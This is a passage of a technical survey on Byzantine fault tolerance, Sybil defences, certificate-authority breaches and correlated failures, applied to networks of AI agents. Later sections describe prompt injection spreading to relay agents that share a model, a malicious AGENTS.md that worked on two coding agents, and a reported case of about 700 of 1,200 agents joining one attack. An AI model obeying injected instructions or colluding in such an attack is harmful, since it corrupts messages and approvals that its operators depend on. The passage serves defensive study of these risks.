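Each agent holds a cryptographic proof that each of its links exists, which nobody can forge unless both ends of the link are compromised. In the first round, every agent signs its proofs and sends them to its neighbours. In each later round, it signs any proofs that are new to it and passes them on. As in agreement with signed messages, a proof must carry one signature for each round so far, which stops compromised agents from releasing it too late. After n−1 rounds, each agent checks whether the map it has built from the proofs contains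 all n agents and has a connectivity above f. If so, it concludes that no f agents can cut the network, and otherwise it warns that they might.

Honest agents always reach the same conclusion, and they never declare the network safe if the compromised agents can separate them. False alarms are possible because two compromised agents can hide the link between them, much as they can deny a certificate in Burmester and Desmedt's trust graph. The damage can be greater here because vertex connectivity covers every pair of agents, including those with a compromised member. Hidden links break at most f/2 disjoint paths between two honest agents, but a compromised agent can hide its links to all f−1 others. NECTAR therefore guarantees a verdict of safe only if the true connectivity is at least 2f, so that at least f+1 remains visible. With f = 3, a network with a connectivity of four or five is safe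 but may trigger a false alarm. Invented links between compromised agents do no harm, because they can't create a route between honest agents that avoids compromised ones.

Bromberg and colleagues ran NECTAR on up to 100 agents, each in its own container on a single server. The amount of data sent depended on the number of links. It was highest with 100 agents and a connectivity of 34, when each agent sent around 500 KB. In a simulated group of 20 drones that could all reach one another, each drone sent about 50 KB with NECTAR and about 1.9 KB with MindTheGap, an older method that assumes all agents are honest. In the worst case, NECTAR's total number of messages grows with the fourth power of the number of agents.

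MindTheGap used fewer resources, but when 35 drones had split into two separate groups, two compromised drones were enough to convince all the honest ones that the network was still connected. Bromberg and colleagues then added signatures to MindTheGap and tried another attack, in which the only links between the two groups ran through compromised drones that behaved correctly towards one group and stayed silent towards the other. With a single compromised drone, about half the honest ones reached the wrong conclusion. NECTAR gave the right answer in every test. Its proof covers all possible attacks, so these experiments are more informative about resource use than about security.

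The test checks only that the connectivity exceeds f, which is what signed messages need. A group that relies on unsigned messages could use the same map but would have to check for a connectivity of at least 2f+1. If the map leaves out a hosted service through which all the agents communicate, they may appear fully linked even though a single failure would cut them all off.

NECTAR needs a known limit on message delays. Bromberg and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can solve the problem without one, since agents couldn't tell whether a message was very late or the network was cut. They also assume that every agent knows how many agents there are and that a compromised agent can't create new identities.

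## 1999 to 2011: Identities that nobody has certified

Every bound so far assumes that at most f agents are compromised and that each party has only one identity. On an open network, anyone can choose a name and generate a key with almost no effort. If nobody checks who is behind a name, one attacker can take part as a hundred agents. Security researchers call these false identities Sybil identities.

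### One vote per identity

Suppose ten honest agents vote on which supplier to pay, with one vote for each identity. An attacker joins under eleven names, each with its own key. All 21 votes carry valid signatures, and the attacker wins by 11 to 10. If each party had only one vote, the attacker would have lost by 10 to 1.

Even fewer identities can defeat an agreement procedure. With ten honest agents and four attacker identities, the group seems to have 14 members, which is enough for f = 4 because 3f+1 is 13. With a fifth attacker identity, the group seems to have 15 members but needs 16. Recruiting more honest agents doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker needs only one more identity for every two of them. As Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) point out in *SybilGuard*, an attacker with unlimited identities can exceed any such threshold.

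Counting message paths fails in the same way. B may take P, Q and R for three separate relays when one attacker runs all three. B can then receive three matching copies of a forged message from A over paths that look disjoint. If A signs its messages, the attacker can't forge them but can still suppress every copy.

### What disjoint trust paths still guarantee

Trust paths still give some protection against invented identities. If only compromised agents have certified these identities, Burmester and Desmedt's lemma implies that at most f disjoint trust paths lead to each one, no matter how many identities are invented.

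Suppose that in the vote, f = 1 and at least two disjoint trust paths lead from A to every other honest agent. Honest agents have certified one of the attacker's identities, but only the attacker has certified the other ten. A can't find two disjoint paths to any of those ten, so it ignores their votes, and the attacker loses 10 to 1.

### When honest agents certify a pseudonym

An attacker does better if it can get honest agents to certify its extra identities. Honest agents may do so carelessly or because the attacker tricks them, as in the edge attacks that Levien and Aiken described. Burmester and Desmedt briefly discuss this case in their 1999 paper, where they call a compromised agent's extra public key a pseudonym.

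If A knows the whole trust graph, it can tolerate up to f careless certifiers by requiring 2f+1 disjoint paths to an agent instead of f+1. Every path to a pseudonym passes through one of the f compromised agents or f careless ones, so at most 2f disjoint paths lead to it. If the trust graph has a connectivity of at least 2f+1, at least that many disjoint paths lead to every real agent.

Burmester and Desmedt state this limit for a single pseudonym. If there are several, the limit must apply to the careless certifiers of all of them combined. Suppose f = 1, P is compromised, and P has two pseudonyms, P′ and P″. Q has carelessly certified P′, and R has carelessly certified P″. If P and P″ also certify P′, A finds three disjoint paths to P′: A–P–P′, A–Q–P′ and A–R–P″–P′. These paths meet the higher requirement, although only one honest agent has certified P′.

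If A doesn't know the trust graph, a single pseudonym can defeat it. Suppose again that f = 1 and that Q has certified P′. P, Q and R have all certified B, but P denies having done so. A finds two disjoint paths to B, through Q and R, and two to P′, through P and Q. If A requires three paths, it rejects B, and if it requires two, it accepts P′. P and P′ can then both certify a false key for B. The paths A–P–B and A–Q–P′–B are disjoint and agree on the false key, so they satisfy the f+1 rule.

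The pseudonym also breaks the test A uses to decide when to stop collecting certificates. A stops once at most f disjoint paths lead to agents that still have certificates to send. When f = 1, P and P′ can both keep inventing certificates forever, so A always has two such paths and never stops. Burmester and Desmedt conclude that an attacker with f compromised agents and one accepted pseudonym effectively controls f+1 agents, and that nothing can then prevent it from taking over the construction of the graph.

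They suggest admitting a new agent only if at least 2f+1 existing agents certify it. At most f of these can be compromised, so at least f+1 honest agents vouched for the newcomer. Even if f of the honest ones were careless, at least one checked properly. A newcomer needs three certifiers if f = 1 and seven if f = 3. If the trust graph already has connectivity 2f+1, the rule also ensures 2f+1 disjoint paths to the newcomer. To verify other agents' keys, the newcomer must start with the correct keys of 2f+1 members.

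The rule works only if the existing members are distinct parties. An attacker that holds 2f+1 identities when the network starts can admit as many more as it likes.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are distinct

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether agents that start as strangers can establish, without a central authority, that they are distinct. His assumptions favor the honest agents. Any agent can broadcast a message that reaches all the others within a known time, and no attacker can block it. Agents can use public-key cryptography, and an identity may be a short code computed from a public key. The model excludes direct links between agents, because a physical link would itself identify a distinct party. Each honest agent presents one identity, while a compromised agent may present several.

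Without an authority, A can either test identities itself or rely on identities that it has already accepted. The only test that can show two identities to be distinct is a task that one party couldn't do alone. Douceur describes three such tasks:

- A asks all identities to reply within a short time, which uses up their communication capacity.
- A sends each identity a large amount of unique data that can't be compressed, and later asks for random excerpts to check that it has stored everything.
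- A sends each identity a random value y and asks for two values x and z such that a hash function, applied to x, y and z in sequence, gives a result ending in n zeros. The only way to find them is trial and error, which takes a time proportional to 2^(n−1), but A can check the answer in one step.

The weakest honest agent must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that agent's resources can pass it under ρ identities. This is Douceur's first lemma. The attacker in the vote would need eleven times the resources of the weakest honest agent.

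According to the second lemma, A has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass the test under one name, free its resources and reuse them to pass under any number of other names. Storage tests are a partial exception, because A can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails. But the test data must fill most of each agent's storage for as long as the checks continue, unless A can use data that it wants to store anyway.

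In the third lemma, A accepts any identity that q already accepted identities vouch for. A group of q compromised agents can then vouch for an unlimited number of invented identities. A single attacker can do this too if it has enough resources to pass A's own test q times. Counting disjoint trust paths instead of vouchers wouldn't help, because A has accepted the attacker's first q identities directly, and a separate path can start from each of them.

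Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest agent can get several identities accepted if the honest agents run their tests at different times. Suppose there are ten honest agents and q = 3. The attacker presents one identity to three of them, a second to another three, and a third to the remaining four. Each identity passes its tests and gets at least three honest vouchers, so A accepts all three. Douceur's fourth lemma gives the general number of accepted identities as the number of honest agents divided by q, rounded down. A group that can tolerate the compromise of a third of its identities can then tolerate the compromise of only a ninth of its parties.

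To avoid these attacks, all agents must have nearly identical resources and test every identity simultaneously, and q must exceed the number of compromised agents in the whole system. Douceur claims that a large distributed system can't realistically meet these conditions, so Sybil attacks are always possible there without a central authority.

Douceur calls the proofs "nearly trivial", and the conclusion depends mostly on his judgement of what is realistic. A few agents on identical machines might meet the conditions, but an open network of machines ranging from laptops to data centres clearly can't. Cloud computing makes the first condition harder to meet, because an attacker can rent extra capacity just for the test.

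A central authority solves the problem only if it can tell parties apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority must give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. Douceur also warns that some systems depend implicitly on an authority. For example, a storage system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses.

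### SybilGuard and SybilLimit: a limit per link

The agents in Douceur's model know nothing about one another except what they learn over the network. But the people who run them may know each other, and an attacker can't create human relationships as easily as keys. Yu and colleagues used this idea in SybilGuard, which they first presented in 2006.

SybilGuard uses a graph in which a link means that two people, such as relatives or colleagues, trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. The two exchange a secret key outside the network, for example by phone. An attacker can create any number of Sybil identities and link them to each other, but it has to deceive a real person to get a link to an honest identity. Yu and colleagues call a link between an honest identity and a Sybil identity an attack edge. If there are many Sybil identities but few attack edges, cutting those edges separates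 a large part of the graph from the rest.

Finding such a cut directly would require a map of the whole graph and a solution to an NP-hard problem. SybilGuard instead sends routes of a fixed length w through the graph. Each identity randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links and keeps this pairing, so all routes that arrive over one link leave over the same outgoing link. Two routes that cross a link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. An honest identity, the verifier, accepts another identity if enough of the verifier's routes meet a route from that identity.

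Routes from two honest identities are likely to meet for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. If there are n honest identities, each route only has to visit about √n effectively random ones. This requires routes of length w on the order of √n log n, or roughly 2,000 steps for a million identities.

A route from a Sybil identity can meet a verifier's route among the honest identities only by crossing an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left, so at most w different routes can emerge from it. Each route can register only one public key with the honest identities it visits, so the verifier accepts at most w Sybil identities per attack edge, or g × w in total for g attack edges.

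This argument assumes that the verifier's own route doesn't cross an attack edge. The chance that a random honest identity's route crosses one is at most gw/n. With g = 50 attack edges, n = 1,000,000 honest identities and w = 2,000, this is 10%. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and covers most honest identities, but not all.

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008) improved the method in *SybilLimit*. Each identity sends out many short routes instead of a few long ones, and the verifier compares only their last links. The researchers tested both protocols on an artificial network with a million honest identities:

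| Protocol | Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | In the million-identity network | Attack edges needed before Sybil identities outnumber honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | Order of √n log n | About 2,000 | About 500 |
| SybilLimit | Order of log n | About 10 | Nearly 100,000 |

The 3f+1 bound fails earlier, once there are half as many Sybil identities as honest ones. In this network, that takes about 250 attack edges with SybilGuard and 50,000 with SybilLimit. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard no longer limits the number of Sybil identities accepted. Yu and colleagues also prove that no protocol based on the same property of social networks can reduce the number accepted per attack edge below some constant, so SybilLimit is within a factor of log n of the best possible.

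If an attacker takes over an honest identity, all its links to other honest identities become attack edges. SybilGuard therefore suggests that each identity keep no more than about 30 links. Even so, one compromised identity with 30 links could bring in 60,000 Sybil identities under SybilGuard or 300 under SybilLimit. This is a serious weakness for AI agents, which a single injected instruction may compromise.

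A cannot learn from either protocol which key belongs to B. When a verifier accepts an identity, it accepts a public key that it can recognise later, without learning who holds it. A still needs certificates to link the key to B. The protocols only limit how many of the identities A deals with are false.

### Measurements of real social networks

Both protocols assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that after on the order of log n steps, a random walk's position is almost independent of its starting point. If some honest identities have few links to the rest, short routes rarely reach them, and a verifier can't distinguish them from Sybil identities.

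Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a bibliography that links computer scientists who have coauthored papers. They found that 10 to 20 steps were enough, and concluded that real social networks are fast mixing.

Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, measured the property directly and disagreed. They calculated how many steps a walk needs from the worst starting point before its distribution is within 0.1 of the long-run distribution, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Even under this requirement, which is much looser than the one in the proofs, small networks of physics co-authors needed 200 to 400 steps. DBLP, YouTube and Facebook needed 100 to about 400, and LiveJournal needed about 1,500 to 2,500.

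The earlier test had removed people with few links before running the protocol. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same with DBLP, mixing became much faster, but the network shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so about three quarters of the original members would have been unable to take part.

Longer routes would include more honest people but weaken the protection. SybilLimit accepts up to one Sybil identity per attack edge for each step in its routes, so routes of 1,500 steps would admit up to 1,500 Sybil identities per attack edge instead of about 10. Mohaisen and colleagues found that walks from typical starting points mixed faster than the worst case, but most still needed more than the 10 or 15 steps used in the SybilLimit experiments.

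*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes. It found that all four in effect look for the close-knit community around the verifier. In an artificial network with two honest communities of 256 members each and few links between them, all four ranked the verifier's community above the other, whose members looked much like Sybil identities. Two companies whose agents mostly deal with colleagues would form a similar network. An attacker can exploit the schemes' reliance on the verifier's community by forming a few links to well-chosen members of it.

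The assumption that attackers can obtain only a few links also failed on at least one large social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examines 667,723 Sybil accounts on Renren, a Chinese network with 120 million users. More than 70% of these accounts had no link to another Sybil account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 to normal users. That is about 155 attack edges per account, so even a limit of one Sybil account per attack edge would have excluded none of them.

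Normal users accepted only 26% of the friend requests from a sample of 1,000 Sybil accounts. But the accounts sent many requests and targeted popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers. Renren caught them by their behaviour. In a test set, a simple rule identified 98.7% of the Sybil accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal ones. The rule considered how many requests an account sent, how many were accepted and how many of its friends knew each other. This method required a central operator with access to everyone's data. Yu and colleagues also object to judging identities by past behaviour, since an attacker can behave well until it is ready to attack.

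A friendship on Renren doesn't show the strong trust that SybilGuard requires, so the Renren data don't refute SybilGuard under its own assumptions. But networks with stronger trust tend to mix slowly, as the physics co-author network did. It is hard to find a network whose links are both difficult for an attacker to obtain and numerous enough to connect all honest members quickly. Alvisi and colleagues, who developed a later defence with provable guarantees, acknowledge in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* that a gap remains between the assumptions of such theories and real attacks, and cite Renren as an example.

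### When several agents share one identifier

In a Sybil attack, one party has many identifiers. Several agents may also share one identifier, for example if a company's agents all sign with the company's key, or if a thief has copied an honest agent's key. In *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (2013, first presented in 2011), Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues calculated how many different identifiers a group needs to reach agreement. In their model, n agents share ℓ identifiers, and up to f agents are compromised. A receiver can tell which identifier a message came from, but not which agent using that identifier sent it.

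The group still needs more than 3f agents. If delays have a known limit, it also needs at least 3f+1 identifiers. That many identifiers are enough because agents sharing one can agree on what to send and act as a single agent if they are all honest. A compromised agent disrupts only the agents that share its identifier, so at most f of the 3f+1 identifiers are affected, which the ordinary bound permits. With only 3f identifiers, a compromised agent can imitate a whole set of honest agents by sending several messages at once under its identifier, so the impossibility proof for three parties applies again.

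If delays are unpredictable, the group needs more than (n+3f)/2 identifiers. The argument resembles the overlap argument for ordinary agreement. An agent can wait for votes from only ℓ−f identifiers, because the other f may belong to compromised agents that stay silent. Any two such sets of votes have at least ℓ−2f identifiers in common. Up to f of these may belong to compromised agents, and up to n−ℓ may each belong to several agents, which can vote differently even if they are honest. At least one of the common identifiers must belong to a single honest agent, so ℓ−2f must be greater than f+(n−ℓ), which is equivalent to ℓ > (n+3f)/2.

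Adding an honest agent can therefore make agreement impossible. With f = 1, four agents with four identifiers can agree. If a fifth agent joins and shares one of those identifiers, the group can't agree, because five agents need more than four identifiers.

The requirement falls to f+1 identifiers, even with unpredictable delays, if a compromised agent can send each recipient only one message per round and agents can count identical messages. For a group of ten agents, the minimum numbers of identifiers are:

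| f | Known delay limit (ℓ > 3f) | Unpredictable delays (ℓ > (n+3f)/2) | One message per recipient per round (ℓ > f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

A limit on messages can thus partly replace distinct identifiers, but it must apply to each agent rather than each identifier, because honest agents that share an identifier would use up each other's allowance.

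All these numbers apply when a compromised agent can't use an identifier it wasn't given. *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* covers the case where compromised agents can forge up to k of the identifiers, where k is at least f. With a known delay limit, agreement is possible if and only if ℓ is greater than 2f+k, or greater than f+k if agents sign their messages and at most k signatures are forgeable. With f = 1 and three forgeable identifiers, a group needs at least six identifiers without signatures and five with them.

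### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents whose database leaked in early 2026, had both many identities per owner and identities that anyone could forge. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz examined the database and found only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Registration had no rate limit, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple loop.

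The platform also had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a human with a script, according to Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026). Humans could post as agents by sending an ordinary web request.

The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner shows how misleading a count of agents can be. If every agent had one vote, an owner with 88 agents could outvote 87 owners with one agent each. Even if all 1.5 million existing agents had been honest and independent, a newcomer could have broken the 3f+1 bound by registering another 750,000. The ratio is an average, so a few owners may account for most of the agents. It also doesn't show that the owners were attackers, since someone may have good reasons to run many agents.

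Counting owners instead would give a more meaningful f. If the 17,000 owners were all distinct parties, the 3f+1 bound would allow up to 5,666 of them to be compromised. However, the 17,000 figure also counts registrations, and one person may have registered as several owners.

The leaked tokens made every identifier on the platform forgeable while the database was open, so k equaled ℓ and the condition ℓ > 2f + k failed for every f.

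## 2004 to 2026: Central authorities and weaknesses that paths share

Many networks deal with Sybil identities by having a central authority check who is behind each name and sign a certificate for that party's key. Websites prove their identity to browsers this way, and AI agents can do the same through a central identity provider. But this usually leaves A with only one trust path to B's key.

In 2004, Burmester and Desmedt examined what an attacker gains by breaking into such an authority. In a certification hierarchy, a root authority certifies the keys of lower authorities, which certify the users' keys. Everyone starts with the root's key. If B is a customer of a lower authority, A's only trust path to B's key runs from the root through that authority. Ruling out a forgery takes f+1 agreeing paths, so a single path protects A only if f is zero.

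An attacker who takes over a lower authority can certify false keys for that authority's customers, for anyone it claims as a customer, and for people who don't exist. An attacker with the root's key can certify false keys for everyone. Keeping the signing keys offline makes a break-in harder, but Burmester and Desmedt object that it slows revocation and doesn't help if the authority itself is dishonest. They recommend 2f+1 disjoint trust paths to each user, which requires 2f+1 certificates per user instead of one.

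### The DigiNotar breach

In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach for the Dutch government. The attacker had compromised all of DigiNotar's certificate servers and created at least 531 false certificates, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Someone used one of these, for google.com, to redirect Iranian users to fake versions of Google's sites, which affected 298,140 internet addresses.

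CIO reported that Fox-IT found DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments but allowed many exceptions in its firewall. The servers therefore offered less independent protection than their number suggested. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that the attack began in mid-June 2011 and that the false certificates were in use for almost two months. DigiNotar didn't immediately tell its customers or the government. The government later withdrew trust in its certificates, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

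Having many authorities doesn't prevent this kind of attack. A browser trusts dozens of them and accepts a website's key if any one has certified it. This corresponds to an acceptance threshold of q = 1, so each additional authority gives attackers another way to forge keys.

### Making false certificates public

Engineers at Google responded to such breaches with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to publish it. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without such promises. Each log uses a tree of hashes, which lets anyone check that the operator hasn't removed or changed earlier entries. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

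A compromised log could promise to publish a certificate and then leave it out, so browsers generally require promises from at least two logs. An attacker who wants to keep a false certificate hidden must therefore compromise the authority and both logs, but compromising the authority alone is still enough to get the certificate accepted. The logs add no trust paths, and they help only after somebody notices the false certificate and gets browsers to reject it.

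An alert that arrives after a day prevents most of the harm if A exchanges messages with B for months, but it comes too late if A has already made an irreversible payment on its first contact with an impostor. B's operator also has to monitor the logs for certificates in B's name, because nobody else can easily tell which are genuine.

### Paths on separate platforms

Adding paths would have protected against the loss of one authority. But Burmester and Desmedt pointed out that an attacker who finds a bug in an operating system can take over every certifier that runs it, perhaps automatically with a worm. The ILOVEYOU virus, for example, spread only to Windows machines, and the internet worm of 1988 only to Unix machines. If all the certifiers run the same operating system, the number of disjoint paths hardly matters.

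Burmester and Desmedt proposed choosing trust paths that share neither a certifier nor a platform. Suppose three paths lead to B's key, and the certifiers on the first all run Windows, those on the second Linux, and those on the third a BSD system. A bug in Windows can then corrupt only one path, and A still gets the right key by majority vote. They require that breaking into half of the platforms cost more than the attacker can afford. This assumes that breaking into two platforms costs much more than breaking into one.

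### Listing the agents that can fail together

The platform rule is a special case of a more general condition, in which the operator replaces the number f with a list of sets. Each set contains agents that an attacker could control at the same time. Hirt and Maurer introduced such lists, called adversary structures, for groups in which every pair of agents has a direct link. Kumar, Goundan, Srinathan and Rangan extended them in 2002 to networks with missing links whose remaining links are two-way. Desmedt, Wang and Burmester proved the condition for one-way links in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions* (2005).

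Their theorem states that A can reliably deliver an unsigned message to B if and only if no two sets on the list together cut A off from B. If two sets do cut A off, B can't tell which one the attacker controls, just as with a cut of 2f agents.

If no two sets on the list together cut A off from B, B can look for a set such that all paths avoiding it deliver the same message, and accept that message. The set the attacker controls always passes this test, because the paths that avoid it contain only honest agents. If a second set also passes, at least one path avoids both sets. That path delivers the true message, so every path that avoids the second set does too.

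Signed messages can get from A to B if no single set of relays that the attacker might control cuts A off from B, because at least one path then has only honest relays.

If the list contains every set of f agents, the familiar path counts follow. One set contains f agents and two sets can together contain up to 2f, so by Menger's theorem signed delivery requires f+1 disjoint paths and unsigned delivery requires 2f+1.

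In the network where A reaches B only through P, Q and R, suppose that P and Q run on one language model and R runs on another. Suppose also that an attacker can take over all agents on either model but not on both, so the list contains {P, Q} and {R}. These two sets together cut A off from B, so unsigned delivery fails despite the three disjoint paths. Signed delivery still works because neither set cuts A off from B by itself.

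The list can also show that an operator needs fewer paths than the counts suggest. Suppose A reaches B through five relays. P, Q and R run on one model, S on a second and T on a third, and the attacker can take over any one model. Up to three agents can fail together, so f is 3 and the usual count requires seven paths. Five are enough here, even without signatures, because no two models cover all five relays. If A sends 100 and P, Q and R deliver 200, a majority vote among the relays gives the wrong answer. Under the set rule, B leaves out each model's relays in turn and checks whether the remaining copies agree. They agree only when B leaves out P, Q and R, so B accepts 100, just as it would if each model had one vote.

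The same reasoning applies to trust paths. A can accept a key if no set on the list touches every path that supports the key. A can be sure of getting the genuine key if no two sets together cut A off from B in the trust graph.

If the message must also stay secret and B can't reply to A, the condition is stricter, and no three sets together may cut A off from B. With two-way links, the condition is again that no two sets together may do so, as *Secure message transmission in the presence of a fully generalised adversary* (2015) explains for parallel lines between a sender and a receiver.

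### Finding paths when agents share platforms

Desmedt and colleagues give each agent a colour that represents its platform, and assume that an attacker can take over all agents of up to k colours. Unsigned delivery then needs at least 2k+1 colours, and signed delivery at least k+1. A network with only the minimum number of colours needs a separate path in each colour, as in the 2004 proposal.

With more colours, the paths may overlap. Suppose A has three message paths with two relays each. The first path uses models X and Y, the second uses Y and Z, and the third uses X and Z. Every two paths share a model, so no two are independent in the 2004 sense. But each model is absent from one path, so signed messages still get through if any one model fails.

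However, the number of paths can become very large. In one construction from the 2005 paper, a network with 21 colours and 121 relays has 352,716 paths from A to B. For each path, some set of ten colours breaks every other path, so an operator who wants to withstand the loss of any ten colours must list every path. Signed messages don't require such a list, because each relay can forward the first valid copy to all its neighbours.

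The condition is easy to check when there are few causes of failure. With five models, an operator can remove each of the ten pairs in turn and see whether A can still reach B. Checking may become impractical when there are many causes. When links rather than agents have colours, finding the smallest number of colours that separates A from B is NP-complete, although finding the smallest number of links is easy.

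Real agents also have more than one colour. P and Q may use the same model, while Q and R send their requests through the same router, so the list contains both {P, Q} and {Q, R}. An operator has to include every shared model, router, host and signing service. A missing entry invalidates the guarantee, as does setting f too low. *Reliable communication via semilattice properties of partial knowledge* (Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas, 2015) studies what agents can achieve with such lists when they know only part of the network.

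### What a shared fault does to the odds

As a baseline for judging how much a shared weakness matters, suppose an attacker compromises each certifier independently with a probability of 5%, and each trust path has two certifiers. A path then fails with a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If A takes a majority vote over three disjoint paths, the vote fails when at least two paths fail, which has a probability of about 2.7%.

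Now suppose that all the certifiers also run on the same model, and that there is a 5% chance someone finds an attack that works on every agent using it. The vote fails if someone finds such an attack, or if no one does but two paths fail separately. The probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027, or about 7.6%.

The table compares this with giving each path its own model. Each model again has a 5% chance of a fault that affects all its agents, and the faults are independent.

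| Disjoint trust paths | Vote fails, no shared fault | Vote fails, all paths on one model | Vote fails, each path on its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

If all paths use one model, the risk never falls below 5%, however many paths the operator adds. Using separate models makes a moderate difference with three paths, and with seven it reduces the risk to about a fifth of what it would be with one shared model.

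The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of sharing, because the shared fault also makes each certifier riskier. If each certifier's total risk instead stays at 5% and half of it comes from the shared fault, three paths fail with a probability of 3.2% instead of 2.7%, which is only slightly worse. With seven paths, the risk is 2.5% instead of 0.2%. An operator who adds paths to get a very low risk therefore loses the most from a shared weakness.

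### Agents built on the same model

Agents that run on the same language model may react in the same way to the same text. This is a particular problem for relays, because they all read the same message. If A's message quotes a web page that contains an injected instruction, every relay on every path receives that instruction. If the relays share a model, an instruction that makes one of them alter the message may well affect them all.

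The classical bounds hold even if all f compromised agents fail for the same reason and coordinate their lies. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models approve an AI system's actions, claims that these bounds assume independent failures, but the proofs don't need that assumption. Independence does matter when the operator chooses f, because a value based on how often individual agents fail will be too low if agents tend to fail together.

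METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined a single attack. A small fixed f would have been far too low in this case. A group would need 2,101 agents to satisfy the 3f+1 bound with f = 700.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

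| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact rates don't apply to current models, but this trend gives no reason to expect that better models will fail more independently.

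These figures don't measure how often an attack on one model works on another, or how often both models are wrong. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than random guessing predicts. The results are better evidence about honest agents that check one another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates weaker ones, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

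### The Honest Quorum Problem

Such mistakes can defeat a vote even if no agent is compromised. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers a group of agents that must approve a change, such as giving an account write access to a company's live servers, before a system carries it out. Each agent follows the voting procedure and signs only one vote. If enough of them wrongly judge a dangerous change safe, they still produce a valid certificate for it.

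He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who signed and how they voted can prevent this unless something limits the agents' mistakes, because the same votes could appear whether the change is safe or dangerous, and the rule has to treat both cases alike. They also prove the general form of the 5% floor in the table. If agents on one model can reach the threshold by themselves, the risk of a bad approval is at least the probability that they all make the same mistake, and adding copies of the model can't reduce it.

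They therefore add two numbers to f. The number e limits how many uncompromised agents will approve the same bad request, and u limits how many will fail to approve a good one, for example because they reject it or answer too late. Both limits hold only with a stated probability, such as 95%. For a group of N agents, the number of approvals required, q, must meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that compromised and mistaken agents can't approve a bad request together.
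- 2q − N > f, so that any two sets of q voters share an honest agent, which won't sign two conflicting approvals.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good request can still pass if the compromised agents don't vote.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven agents and f = 1. If all seven are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, a safe threshold would need seven approvals, but the group can count on only four, so no threshold works. If the agents use three families of models, with e = 2 and u = 1, exactly five approvals meet all the conditions. Seven agents are enough in this case because a mistaken agent still votes only once. Treating the two mistaken agents as compromised would raise f to 3 and require ten agents.

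Finding e is the hard part. He and Yu suggest testing the group on requests whose correct answers are known, and repeating the tests whenever a model, prompt or tool changes. If the group wrongly approves none of 500 bad requests, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrongful approval is below about 0.6%. This bound applies only to requests like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. The paper is a preprint from OpenKedge, whose research programme includes approval systems of this kind, and it reports no measurements of real groups.

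### How far diversity helps

Using different models and operators might reduce the weaknesses that paths share, and Kim and colleagues found some support for this. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points. When 20 models rated how well applicants fitted a job, sharing a company made no clear difference.

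Changing companies and architectures therefore reduces the correlation, but much of it remains. On HuggingFace, a typical pair of models that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both erred, roughly three times the random rate. He and Yu cite a study of code written by language models in which mixing models made the results more robust, but the models' errors still clustered.

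Models from different companies can also behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. An operator who put these two models on separate paths would probably gain very little.

The same attack can also work on agents from different companies. The malicious AGENTS.md file from the Downloads folder worked on both Codex and Claude Code, so using one on each path would not have stopped it. An operator should try the same attacks on two models before listing them separately, and put them in one set if the attacks often work on both.

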